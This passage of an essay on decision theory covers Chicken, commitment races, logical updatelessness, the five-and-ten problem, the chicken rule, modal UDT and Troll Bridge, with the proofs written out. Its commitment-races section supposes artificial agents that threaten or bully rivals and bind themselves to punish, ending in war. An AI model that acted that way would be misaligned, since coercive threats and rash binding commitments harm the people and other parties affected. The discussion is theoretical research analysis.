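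A driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window gains an advantage only if the other driver sees her do it. The other driver can prevent this by wearing a blindfold, and if both are blindfolded, neither has a reason to throw away her steering wheel. But wearing a blindfold is also a kind of commitment, because a blindfolded driver has to act on what she believed before the game, and an opponent who can see the blindfold can take that into account.

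Being predictable can also be purely a disadvantage. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins a dollar from the other if the coins match and loses a dollar if they differ. A player whose choice the other can predict loses every time. If a short argument shows that the matching player will choose heads, her opponent can follow it and choose tails. She also loses if the argument shows that she will choose tails. Her best plan is to toss the coin, which gives her an expected payoff of zero whatever her opponent does. If she has no source of randomness, she wants her choice to depend on a calculation too long for her opponent to do.

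More computing power thus helps a player in matching pennies, both to predict and to avoid being predicted. Two deterministic players can't both predict each other perfectly, because one would then make the coins match and the other would make them differ. Omicron, by contrast, rewards the agent for being predictable in the right way. In Chicken, a driver benefits if her opponent expects her to dare and suffers if her opponent expects her to swerve.

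### Logical time

Abram Demski calls this kind of order among calculations logical time. Suppose a chess player considers moving her bishop, plays out the next few moves in her head, sees that she loses, and moves something else. Her actual move depends on how the imagined game went, so she is logically later than that game, even though it never takes place on the board. Demski offers the idea as an informal aid to intuition and says he isn't asking anyone to define it formally.

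An agent that predicts another is trying to be logically later than the other's choice. Two agents who try to predict each other both want to be later. Demski points out that this isn't always wise, since in Chicken it is better to be earlier. Forecaster is later than Darer and does worse as a result. In matching pennies, the later player wins. In a Nash equilibrium, game theory's standard solution, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, which in effect places each player after the other.

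The order of events in logical time can differ from their order in clock time. In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, the driver judges from the passenger's face whether the passenger will pay later. He can do this only because people's faces are generally connected to their later behaviour. Demski places that connection earlier in logical time than both the driver's judgement and the payment. Logical time may also contain loops, as when the agent's choice depends on a forecast that depends on the choice.

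In one picture of logical time, a theorem prover works through proofs from shortest to longest, and a fact is early if its proof is short. The PA and ZFC example needs two dimensions, because the agent has longer proofs and the predictor has stronger axioms, so each is later than the other in one respect. According to the agent's theory, the predictor finished long ago and nothing can influence it. But we can see from outside that agents who act as though they control the forecast do better.

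Computing time and the strength of axioms are nearly the same dimension for a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. A logical inductor gradually learns to predict what stronger theories would prove, so more time can largely substitute for stronger axioms. The loop still occurs, because if an agent with a lot of computing time settles into a reliable pattern, an inductor that has run for much less time can learn the pattern and forecast the agent's choices. Such a forecast can always be wrong, since the only way to be certain of a calculation's result is to carry it out.

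The thousand-step Forecaster wins because of its default, and a driver with unlimited computing power could adopt the same default, so the Forecaster's win doesn't imply that agents should compete to be stupid. An agent gains influence because its choice doesn't respond to the other agent's, and because the other agent can find this out.

### Commitment races

If being earlier is an advantage, agents have a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes agents who choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. He calls them both bullies and cowards. They will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and they will give in to any credible threat unless they have a reputation to protect. When two of them meet, whichever commits first can dictate terms, so each wants to commit before learning what the other has done. As before,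 "first" refers to what each agent knows about the other when it decides, not to clock time.

The worst case is when two agents make commitments without knowing about each other's. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial agents who each think briefly about game theory and then bind themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are respectable rules for dividing the gains from an agreement, but they sometimes give different divisions. Years later the agents meet, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and they go to war over the difference. Both would have done better to think longer before committing, but each feared that the other would commit first.

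Yudkowsky replied that only agents who respond foolishly to a committed opponent get into such races. Suppose he and another person have ten dollars to divide. He thinks five each is fair, but she demands six and threatens to leave them both with nothing if he refuses. He would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. She would then expect slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5 dollars, so she would gain nothing by demanding six, however early she did it.

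The same method works in Chicken, but it lowers the defender's expected payoff against a driver who has committed to dare. Suppose the defender dares with probability r against such a driver. The committed driver expects (1 − r) − 10r, which is no more than the 0 she would get from mutual swerving once r reaches 1/11. At that probability, the defender expects about −1.82, compared with −1 from always swerving. The policy is worthwhile if opponents choose their commitments by forecasting how others will respond, but it only adds crashes against an opponent who would have dared regardless.

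Dai is less confident than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory. He has thought about the problem on and off since 2009, and he doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky granted that there is a structural problem he doesn't know how to resolve, and said he had been describing properties that a solution should have. His rule also depends on an idea of the fair division, and the two agents in Kokotajlo's example go to war because they disagree about which division is fair.

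Some proposals are meant to slow the race down. In one protocol, every commitment has a waiting period before it binds. At the end of the period, the agent confirms or withdraws the commitment, and may base this decision on what the others have decided. All parties would have to accept the waiting period, and they could still end up racing over the final decisions.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) at first argued that a superintelligent system could escape such pressure by not simulating its rivals until it had committed. Within days its author doubted whether both sides could think clearly about their commitments and complete them first, and on 16 April 2025 reported a potentially fatal flaw. The more modest claim that remains is that if both sides race and end up with slightly overlapping demands, the proposed method may keep a small conflict from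 becoming a disaster. Most of Kokotajlo's worry still applies, since refusing to look at the other side doesn't stop anyone from committing too early.

### Choosing a policy before using one's calculations

An agent facing Parfit's driver does well if it chooses a policy for all possible observations and keeps to it after seeing the city. Logical updatelessness applies the same idea to the results of the agent's own calculations. Before using what it computes about the predictor, the agent chooses a rule that assigns an action to each possible result. It then computes as much as it likes and follows the rule.

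In the pseudocode problem there are two possible results, "full" and "empty", and so four rules:

| Choice on computing "full" | Choice on computing "empty" | What the predictor does | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | Fills the box | 1,000,000 |
| Two-box | Two-box | Leaves it empty | 1,000 |
| One-box | Two-box | Fills it, given a large enough budget | 1,000,000 |
| Two-box | One-box | Leaves it empty | 0 |

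The agent in the original run two-boxes whether it computes "full" or "empty". An agent that always does the opposite of the forecast gets nothing, because a proof that it one-boxes would lead it to two-box, so a predictor with a sound theory never finds one. For an agent that one-boxes only on computing "full", a proof that it one-boxes would make it one-box, which is the assumption of Löb's theorem. Critch's version of the theorem for bounded proof searches then implies that the predictor finds such a proof if its budget is large enough. With a smaller budget, the box stays empty and this agent collects only 1,000 dollars. An agent that always one-boxes still gets the million, because the proof about its choice is far shorter. The conditional rule does better only if the predictor is too weak to find even that short proof, in which case it earns 1,000 dollars and always one-boxing earns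 nothing.

This is why people propose logical updatelessness here. It lets an agent think for as long as it likes without losing its influence over its predictors. But the table is based on the assumption that we know what the predictor would do under each rule. An agent with fixed code will follow only one rule, so the other three rows are still logical counterfactuals.

A harder objection concerns when the agent should choose its policy. It has to do some arithmetic first to understand the problem and compare the rules. If it chooses very early, it may commit itself to something stupid, but if it waits, it may already have worked out that the other driver dares, and then it swerves. In Dai's later version of UDT, the agent runs a logical inductor for a while and then fixes its policy using the inductor's current probabilities, but nothing in the theory determines how long to run it. The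 timing matters in Chicken, where an agent that thinks fewer than 10% of its opponents are Darers will commit to daring, whatever it later computes. If its opponent began with the same opinion, they crash.

One suggestion is that instead of committing in advance, the agent can wait until a situation arises and then do what it would have committed to beforehand if it had been as intelligent as it is now. Kokotajlo objected that this leaves open how much of the agent's present knowledge the imagined earlier self should have. If the earlier self knows that threats of this kind are common, it may decide to give in to them, and the agent gains nothing. If it knows too little, it makes commitments that look foolish in hindsight. Kokotajlo recalls resolving to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and says he is glad he had no way to bind himself.

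Defenders of updatelessness reply that an updateless agent can include "learn more, then respond to what you learn" among its policies and will choose it wherever it looks best, so the agent should do at least as well as one that always updates. This is true according to the agent's initial beliefs, but whether it is actually true depends on how good those beliefs are. For example, an agent that starts out expecting every regularity to reverse itself moves further from the truth with each observation. Critics add that the world, especially the other agents in it, is so complicated that any initial beliefs will leave out possibilities that matter.

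Open-minded updatelessness is a response to that last problem. An open-minded agent still evaluates policies from its initial standpoint, but when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never conceived of, it extends its initial beliefs to cover that possibility and chooses its policy again. This keeps it from holding to a commitment it made only because it hadn't thought of the possibility. But it must decide in hindsight how likely it would have considered that possibility. Suppose the new possibility is a rival who has already committed to daring. If the agent lets its present knowledge set that probability near 1, it will swerve, as Forecaster does. If it sets the probability low, it may dare and crash.

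## The five-and-ten problem: a proof that defeats the better option

An agent's proofs about itself can lead it to a bad choice even when nobody is trying to predict it. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that wants only money chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. It knows its own source code and that of its universe. It should take the ten, but an agent that chooses by searching for proofs can end up taking the five.

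Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out this problem for updateless decision theory. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with two short programs, each of which can refer to the other's code:

```
def A():
    spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
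        with x and y taken from 0, 5, 10
    if the search finds one with x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10

def U():
    if A() == 10: return 10
    if A() == 5: return 5
```

The agent looks for a proof that the five is worth more, and takes the ten if it finds none. If the search is long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the five, though it's hard to see how one could exist.

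### The spurious proof, line by line

Let P be the sentence "taking 5 yields 5, and taking 10 yields 0":

(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0).

1. Suppose that PA proves P.
2. The agent then finds the proof, if it searches for long enough. Since 5 > 0, it returns 5.
3. By its own code, U() returns 5. The first half of P is therefore true.
4. The agent has not returned 10, so "A() = 10" is false and the second half of P is vacuously true.
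5. Lines 1 to 4 only trace what the two programs do, and PA can trace it too. So ⊢ □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ P.
7. P therefore does have a proof. The agent finds it and returns 5.

(Because the agent's search is finite, a full proof uses Critch's bounded version of the theorem, which is why the search has to be long enough.)

Line 4 is the vacuous step. It doesn't depend on the actual payoff for taking the ten, so the same reasoning would show that taking the ten yields a million dollars. The proof is still valid because P means only that the agent does not both take the ten and receive something other than 0, which is true of an agent that takes the five. P does not describe what would happen if the agent took the ten.

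PA also proves A() = 10 → U() = 10 directly from the code of U(). This doesn't contradict the earlier implication about the ten. Together they imply A() ≠ 10, which is true. The earlier implication is vacuously true because the agent avoids the ten, and the agent does so because it finds the proof of that implication.

Checking proofs more carefully does not prevent this failure. In Slepnev's example, an agent receives a proof from outside, checks that it is valid, and follows it if it shows that some action is best. A malicious proof searcher can give this agent a spurious proof, which passes the check because it is valid. More thought doesn't help either, since it only gives the agent more time to find such proofs.

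### Short proofs and known search orders

Demski and Garrabrant admit that the agent above is somewhat contrived, because it takes the five if it finds a proof and the ten by default. A less contrived agent would look for any proof that gives a utility for each action, then take the better action. Its choice depends on which proof it finds first. If it checks shorter proofs first, it takes the ten, because the proof that gives the correct utilities is short and follows directly from the code of U().

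This works only while the universe is simple. Suppose U() returns the five immediately but runs a very long calculation before returning the ten. The payoffs are the same, but a genuine proof now has to follow the whole calculation, while a spurious proof can skip it because it doesn't need to establish what the ten pays. Demski and Garrabrant note that spurious proofs don't get much longer as the universe gets harder to predict, so in a complicated universe the shortest proof is likely to be spurious. Proof length also depends on how the formal system is set up. In the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011), Slepnev says he could make any test based on proof length fail by changing the system to make some proofs longer.

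*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) gives a version of the problem that doesn't depend on proof length. The agent has a halting oracle, which it uses to check whether PA proves any given sentence. For each action, the agent tries the possible utilities in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves the action yields. Suppose it tries 0 first for taking the ten and 5 first for taking the five. If PA proved A() ≠ 10, it would also prove, vacuously, that taking the ten yields 0. The agent would then record 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, and it would take the five. A proof of A() ≠ 10 would therefore make A() ≠ 10 true, so by Löb's theorem PA proves it.

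This derivation needs the agent's search order as a premise. Without it, PA could not derive "the agent acts on this proof" from "a proof of this utility exists". If that step were always available, the same argument would also prove that the agent takes the ten, and PA would be inconsistent. Benson-Tilsen works out the agent's choice for every search order. With the two bills, the agent takes the five exactly when the first utility it tries for the ten is lower than both 5 and the first utility it tries for the five.

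### Uncertainty about one's own action

Demski and Garrabrant argue that the spurious proof often goes through even when the agent is uncertain about its own actions. Such uncertainty is reasonable, because an agent that knows its source code perfectly still can't be certain that its hardware will run the code correctly, so it should give each action some probability. But an agent that is 95% certain it faces the five-and-ten problem can go wrong in the usual way within that 95%.

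Uncertainty also makes the expected utility of an unlikely action well defined, but not necessarily sensible. Suppose an agent takes the left path unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. The agent expects that if it goes right, it is probably malfunctioning, which would have many other bad consequences, so it keeps going left even if the right path is better. Soares and Fallenstein add that such an agent, supposing that it took the best action, would pay a significant sum to be reset. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* likewise finds that uncertainty helps little, and attributes the problem to treating the fact that one made a choice as information about how good the choice is.

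A reader of Slepnev's 2011 post suggested reasoning as if every agent had a small chance of being replaced by one that acts at random. Slepnev objected that this works only if all copies of the agent are replaced together. Suppose that an agent in Newcomb's problem normally two-boxes, and that it and the copy the predictor consults are replaced independently. On the rare occasions when the agent one-boxes, the copy has almost certainly two-boxed, so box B is empty. The agent's choice is no longer correlated with the prediction, so one-boxing looks 1,000 dollars worse, as it does to a CDT agent.

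A more thorough remedy is to make the agent take each action occasionally, at times it can't predict. In the five-and-ten problem, it would sometimes take the ten and learn how much it gets. But an action taken unpredictably can have different results from the same action taken as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read her source code. If she steals only as a rare random experiment, the interviewer may be unable to foresee the theft, or may not think a single anomaly worth punishing. She then learns from her experiments that stealing is profitable, even though an applicant who stole as a policy would not get the job.

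### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov proposed a different remedy in 2011: the agent should do whatever it proves that it won't do. In his own words, "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". This is the chicken rule, also known as playing chicken with the universe. Slepnev's 2011 post puts it at the start of the agent's program:

```
def A():
    for each action a:
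        if PA proves A() ≠ a: return a
    for each action a:
        find a utility u such that PA proves A() = a → U() = u
    return the action with the highest u
```

The rule prevents the agent from proving in advance what it will do. This is easiest to show for an agent that checks only proofs up to some fixed length.

1. Suppose the agent's search finds a proof of A() ≠ a.
2. By the chicken rule, the agent returns a.
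3. The agent's run is a finite computation, so PA can verify it step by step. Hence ⊢ A() = a.
4. But ⊢ A() ≠ a as well, so PA is inconsistent.

So if PA is consistent, the agent never finds a proof that rules out any of its actions. It also can't find a proof that it will take a particular action, unless that proof is so close to the length limit that there is no room for the extra line ruling out its other actions. PA does contain longer proofs of what the agent does, because the agent's whole run is finite, but the agent doesn't search that far.

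With an oracle, the search has no length limit. PA can't always confirm the oracle's answer that no proof exists, so line 3 may fail, and the argument then needs PA to be sound, not just consistent. If PA ruled out any actions, the agent would take one of them, and PA would have proved a falsehood. Slepnev first wrote that this would make PA inconsistent, and changed the word to "unsound" when a reader corrected him.

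The spurious proof now fails at line 2. A proof of P, combined with the honest implication, gives a proof that the agent does not take the ten, and the chicken rule then makes the agent take it. PA can therefore no longer prove that a proof of P would make P true. If PA is sound, the only utilities it proves are 10 for the ten and 5 for the five, so the agent takes the ten. An agent with a finite search gets the same protection if it searches through somewhat longer proofs for A() ≠ a than for utilities. The extra length lets it find a proof that combines an honest and a spurious implication to rule an action out.

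For the agents in Benson-Tilsen's model, something like the chicken rule is unavoidable. An agent given only the actions and the possible utilities can guarantee the best available payoff only by trying the highest possible utility first for every action. If PA proved that the agent would not take some action, the agent would then record the highest utility for that action and so favor it.

But Benson-Tilsen is not satisfied with the rule. An agent that follows it seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and might delete the rule if it could rewrite its code. The rule also doesn't carry over easily to agents that use probabilities. The obvious counterpart is to immediately take any action that has probability zero, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, this may only raise the probability to an infinitesimal. Someone might also punish the agent for acting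 on the rule, as the troll does in Troll Bridge.

### Updateless decision theory by proof search

Proof-based updateless decision theory gets the effect of the chicken rule by searching outcomes from best to worst. The same kind of search can misjudge a program that always returns Low, but it does better here, where the agent is choosing its own policy. If PA proved that the agent would not choose some policy, it would also prove, vacuously, that the policy leads to the best outcome. The agent would then return that policy, which is impossible if PA is sound, unless it had already returned another policy with a proof of the best outcome. In that case, it gets the best outcome anyway. Modal UDT is the same algorithm written in provability logic, a simple language whose formulas combine sentences with "and", "or", "not" and □.

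Soares and Fallenstein demonstrate the procedure on a blackmail problem. A researcher who has an agent's original source code can release a virus that will cost them both 150 million dollars unless the agent pays him 100 million. He releases it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. A CDT agent pays once the virus is out, because paying costs less than refusing. The proof-based agent first looks for an action that would let it lose nothing, the best outcome. It finds no proof that paying would do this, because the researcher blackmails agents who pay, but it finds a proof that refusing would, because the researcher's analysis of its code would show that it refuses. So it refuses, and he never releases the virus.

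This procedure doesn't specify where the agent's copies are or who is predicting it, so the agent has to discover that through its proofs. Slepnev's version with the explicit chicken rule one-boxes in Newcomb's problem for the same reason, and he says the proof transfers easily to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players run the same program. More generally, his agent takes whichever action is provably optimal in its formal system, if there is one.

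There is also a theorem about modal UDT for the broad class of problems in which the outcome provably depends only on the action an agent takes, not on how the agent arrived at it. For any such problem, there is a true sentence that can be added to PA so that modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent could get. To prove this, let the added sentence state which outcome each action brings. The agent can then prove that the best action leads to the best attainable outcome. It cannot prove that any action leads to a better one. If it could, it would take that action and, since its axioms are true, get an outcome that no agent can get.

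This looks like a small achievement because an axiom can simply list the right answers. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves something more useful. On any problem of this class, modal UDT does at least as well as any given rival that provability logic can describe, as long as modal UDT's proof system can prove what the rival would do there and what it would get. The extra axioms needn't be tailored to the problem. A sufficiently strong consistency statement is enough, such as the statement that PA is consistent, or that PA with this axiom added is consistent, and so on.

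The theorem lets the proof system depend on the problem, and would be false if it didn't. For any fixed agent, one can write a problem that computes what that agent does and rewards only agents that do something else. The fixed agent always loses, while a trivial program that returns the other action wins. The theorem also fails when the outcome depends on what PA can prove about an agent and not just on what the agent does. For example, one problem might reward an agent if PA proves that it takes action a, and another might reward it if PA proves that it doesn't take a. A program with a fixed action can win either problem, but no agent that provability logic can describe wins both. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, so an agent that acts on what PA proves would act the same way in both problems. A proof in PA that the agent acts differently in the two problems would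 therefore show that PA is consistent, and PA can't prove its own consistency.

Proof-based agents can also do badly in games with other players. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, taken from Slepnev, in which a person and a proof-based agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player is paid their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The person, who knows only that the agent is a powerful predictor, writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1. As in Agent Simulates Predictor, the better predictor does worse. The chicken rule doesn't help, because the agent's proof that 1 is its best reply is genuine.

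### Does it matter that no real reasoner works like this?

These agents act in deterministic worlds, know their own source code, and choose by consulting proofs, often with an oracle's help. Critics object that real reasoners are nothing like this. A person deciding between two bills doesn't know for certain which she will take, so she can treat both options as possible. Defenders answer that the strict assumptions expose the problem, since without determinism and known source code there is less reason to think about impossible actions.

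Demski and Garrabrant say they aren't worried that future machines will run into trouble by deducing their own actions. They think the possibility of an agent knowing its own action shows that we are confused about what it means for an action to have consequences. This confusion appears even when everything about the world is known and the agent only has to pick the larger sum of money. They compare themselves to a theorist whose abstract model a programmer considers too slow to run, though the theorist never meant anyone to run it.

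People take the ten even when they know beforehand that they will. A person asked what would happen if she took the five instead may give an absurd answer, such as that she would have to be blind. This does her no harm because the five is the worse option. The formal agent loses five dollars because its absurd belief is about the ten.

The right answer seems so easy partly because we look at the problem from outside. We can put one agent into it, see what that agent earns, and then try another. To do this, we must already have divided the universe into an agent and a world with a gap for the agent to fill, which Demski and Garrabrant consider most of the work. The agent can't view the problem from outside. Demski and Garrabrant allow that there may be no correct counterfactuals, only ones that agents invent, but they think the problem would remain, because intelligent agents do somehow manage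 to make decisions.

The five-and-ten agent is a poor model of any actual decision-maker, as its critics say, but the cosmic-ray agent makes a similar mistake without proofs, an oracle or certainty about its own action. It avoids the right path because of what it expects to happen there, so it never finds out that the expectation is wrong.

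## Troll Bridge for an agent that acts on proofs

The chicken rule keeps an agent from proving that it will avoid an action, which is enough to block the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. An agent that looks for the best outcomes first gets the same protection. Troll Bridge is a decision problem in which an agent with this protection still proves that the better action leads to disaster and so refuses to take it.

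In the story, a traveller wants to cross a bridge that has a troll under it. The troll blows up the bridge with her on it if and only if she crosses for a dumb reason, such as faulty logic. She can go through the stream instead. Crossing safely is worth 10, going through the stream is worth 0, and being blown up is worth −10.

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) credits all of the results to Sam Eisenstat and, with less certainty, the story to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Eisenstat's presentation, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, doesn't use the story of the bridge and the troll. In it, action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while action 2 always yields 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that doing so yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Eisenstat was targeting a conjecture from a MIRI workshop that the lengths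 of proofs can justify some logical counterfactuals. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* calls this conjecture the "trolljecture".

### The troll and the agent as programs

To write the troll as a program, we need a precise meaning for "a dumb reason". If PA is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, so an agent that acts on proofs in PA can find a proof in favour of any action. The troll therefore checks whether PA is inconsistent, which is written □⊥.

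```
def U():
    if A() == cross and PA is inconsistent: return -10
    if A() == cross: return 10
    return 0

def A():
    if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 10": return cross
    if PA proves "A() = stay → U() = 10":  return stay
    if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 0":  return cross
    if PA proves "A() = stay → U() = 0":   return stay
    return stay
```

These searches have no length limit, so the agent needs an oracle, as some earlier proof-based agents did. PA can still express "PA proves this sentence" and reason about what the agent does in each case. Drawing conclusions from the agent's source code doesn't run into the halting problem here, because the halting problem only rules out a general method that works for every program, and a proof about one particular program may still exist.

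The agent can cross only because of its first test. The third test also returns "cross", but the agent never gets that far with a proof that would satisfy it. U() never returns 0 when the agent crosses, so a proof that crossing brings 0 would give a proof that the agent doesn't cross. PA would then prove, vacuously, that crossing brings 10, and the agent would already have crossed at the first test. PA can follow this argument. If "cross" is short for A() = cross, and U for U(), we have

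⊢ cross ↔ □(cross → U = 10).

In words, PA proves that the agent crosses if and only if PA proves that crossing brings 10.

### The proof that crossing brings disaster

The agent's own theory can carry out all of the following reasoning.

1. Suppose □(cross → U = −10), so that PA proves that crossing brings −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. Then □(cross → U = 10), because the agent crosses only if this proof exists.
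4. Hence □(not cross). PA proves that crossing brings −10 and that it brings 10, and U can't have both values.
5. Also □□(cross → U = 10). By D3, PA can verify that the proof in line 3 exists.
6. Hence □(cross). PA can read the agent's code, so it can infer from the existence of that proof that the agent crosses.
7. Hence □⊥. By lines 4 and 6, PA proves a sentence and its negation.
8. The agent has crossed and PA is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and U = −10.
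9. Dropping the supposition in line 2 gives cross → U = −10.
10. Dropping the supposition in line 1 gives □(cross → U = −10) → (cross → U = −10).
11. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ cross → U = −10.

The agent has now proved that crossing leads to an explosion. If PA is consistent, the agent can't also prove that crossing brings 10. Such a proof would make the agent cross, and PA could verify that it crosses. PA would then prove that U is both 10 and −10. So the first test fails, and the agent doesn't cross and gets 0.

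### Two gaps in the published proof

Demski's post reaches line 7 more quickly. An agent that crosses must have proved that crossing brings either 10 or 0, and the post concludes that PA is inconsistent because neither number equals −10. But the two conflicting implications about crossing only get us to line 4, because PA can prove both without contradiction as long as the agent doesn't cross. The five-and-ten agent's theory, for example, proves both that taking the ten yields 10 and that it yields 0, and it remains consistent.

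Two comments on the post supply the missing step. In the first, □(cross → U = 10) follows vacuously from □(not cross), and the argument then continues as in lines 5 to 7. The second uses the fact that a consistent PA can't prove that this agent stays. Line 4 contradicts that fact, so PA must be inconsistent. The fact follows from the order of the agent's search. If PA proved that the agent stays, it would also prove vacuously that crossing brings 10, and the agent would cross. Both repairs therefore rely on the same mechanism, which replaces the chicken rule in agents of this kind.

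The order of the suppositions causes another difficulty. The post supposes first that the agent crosses, then that PA proves crossing is bad, and it applies Löb's theorem before dropping the first supposition. A commenter objected that this isn't valid in general. Löb's theorem applies only when □P → P is itself a theorem. Under a supposition S, we have proved only S → (□P → P), and S → P need not follow.

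The commenter's counterexample takes S to be □P → P. Then S → (□P → P) is trivially true, so the disputed inference would let PA prove (□P → P) → P for every P. If P is a contradiction, this is equivalent to □⊥, so PA would prove its own inconsistency.

The proof above avoids the problem because it discharges both suppositions before it uses Löb's theorem, so line 10 is a theorem of PA. The commenter also noted that the inference is valid under a supposition S if the box stands for provability in PA with S added as an axiom. The published order is also valid for this reason. PA proves "cross → U = −10" exactly when PA with "cross" as an extra axiom proves U = −10, so the box in the proof already stands for provability with the supposition added.

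The argument passes through the inconsistency of PA, but it works because the troll responds to □⊥ itself, not merely because anything follows from a contradiction. If a contradiction were enough, a similar argument would prove that crossing implies 1 = 2. Suppose that PA proves "cross → 1 = 2" and that the agent crosses. It follows, much as before, that PA is inconsistent. But this means only that PA proves 1 = 2. PA can't infer from □⊥ that 1 equals 2, so this argument fails at a step that Troll Bridge doesn't need.

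### What is strange about the agent's conclusion

The bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and PA can't prove its own consistency, so an agent that acts only on proofs can't establish that crossing is safe. It is therefore unsurprising that the agent stays off the bridge. If it had found no proof about crossing, it would also have stayed and got 0. Demski objects instead to the agent's reasoning, because he thinks it should be uncertain what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain that the bridge would blow up.

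By the code of U(), a crossing brings −10 only if PA is inconsistent. The agent therefore also proves that if it crosses, PA is inconsistent. The converse is provable too, because an inconsistent PA would prove that crossing brings 10, along with everything else, and the agent would cross. So

⊢ cross ↔ □⊥.

This makes the proof different from the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem, where PA could prove that the agent wouldn't take the ten, and therefore that the implication about the ten was vacuous. Here PA can't prove that the agent stays, because by the equivalence that would prove PA's own consistency. The agent's search order has the same effect as the chicken rule, but the agent still has a proof that crossing is bad. Only someone who accepts that PA is consistent can see that the agent never crosses and that the implication is vacuous.

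If PA is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, the bridge is safe, and a program whose only line is "return cross" would get 10. U() depends on the agent's action and a fact of arithmetic, but not on the agent's reasons, so this is one of the problems where adding a suitable true axiom lets modal UDT get the best available outcome. "PA is consistent" is such an axiom here. An agent that searches for proofs in PA with this extra axiom immediately proves that crossing brings 10, and crosses.

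This helps only against a troll that checks PA. If the troll instead checks the agent's stronger theory, the same eleven-line proof works for that theory, because Löb's conditions hold for it too. We could add another axiom that the stronger theory is consistent, but the troll could check the resulting theory as well. No consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency, so adding such axioms cannot help against a troll that always checks the theory the agent uses.

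### Whether the agent thinks it controls arithmetic

One commenter thought the reasoning sounded sane in ordinary words. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent reasoner can do that, so the bridge would blow up, and it should not cross.

These remarks can be turned into a short proof:

1. If the agent crosses, then □(cross → U = 10). PA can verify this, so □(cross) as well.
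2. PA therefore proves U = 10. U() returns 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
3. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which PA can prove about itself, PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge.

Eisenstat's proof also uses Gödel's theorem. He adds to PA the assumption that the agent takes action 1 and doesn't get 0, and shows that the resulting theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, the theory is then inconsistent, so PA proves that the agent gets 0 if it takes action 1.

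The short proof weakens one of Demski's complaints. He finds it absurd for the agent to be sure that the bridge will collapse when, in a sense, its only reason for thinking so is that it thinks so. Unlike the short proof, the longer one is open to this complaint because it starts by supposing that PA proves crossing is bad. The short proof still involves some self-reference, since Gödel's theorem is a special case of Löb's, but it also gives the agent a reason that anyone can check: the agent crosses only if it finds a proof that a consistent PA could not contain.

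Demski's other complaint is that the agent reasons as if it could control whether PA is consistent. Those who defend the agent reply that its action depends on whether PA is consistent, not the reverse. In one example, an agent jumps off a roof if and only if he can falsely prove that jumping is wise. He doesn't choose whether to be insane by choosing whether to jump. Another commenter said that the consistency of the reasoning system controls what the agent does, so it is a mistake to say that the action controls the consistency.

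Demski doesn't dispute this description, and he doesn't claim that the agent has any opinion about causes. The agent checks whether each action implies some result, then chooses as it would if the action caused that result. He compares this to a causal decision theorist saying that EDT treats correlation as causation, even though an EDT agent wouldn't describe itself that way.

In the smoking example, an EDT agent doesn't smoke because smoking would be evidence of the lesion that causes cancer. In Troll Bridge, an inconsistency plays the role of the lesion. It would lead the agent to cross and the troll to blow up the bridge. The agent doesn't cross because crossing would be evidence of the inconsistency. Proof-based agents and EDT agents both evaluate an action by adding it to what they know, as though they had observed themselves taking it, and working out what the world is then like. Demski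 has come to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion", since he is generally dissatisfied with how people set up the original.

A commenter offered a bolder defence, in which the agent says that it can control whether PA is consistent, and so can everything else. Suppose that someone who reasons in PA sees a rolling ball stop and also sees it keep rolling. That would make PA inconsistent, so PA's consistency depends on the ball too. On this view, people are sure that no ball could do both only because they assume that PA is consistent, and the agent can't assume that.

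Demski replies that PA proves that nothing both happens and doesn't happen, so an agent that reasons in PA can rule out such a ball even if it doesn't know whether PA is consistent. An agent can doubt its formal theory without doubting that the world is free of contradictions. This seems right, and it answers the comparison with the ball, but it doesn't show that the agent is wrong about the bridge. Demski doesn't find it absurd in advance that an agent could make PA inconsistent by doing something PA proves it won't do. He objects because the belief seems circular and because agents that think this way do badly.

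The same commenter answered that, seen from outside, an agent with this code really does cross only if PA is inconsistent, so it is right about what kind of agent it is. An agent that acted only when certain that its logic was consistent would never do anything, because that certainty doesn't exist. The commenter didn't think this was the agent's fault.

### A queen sacrifice

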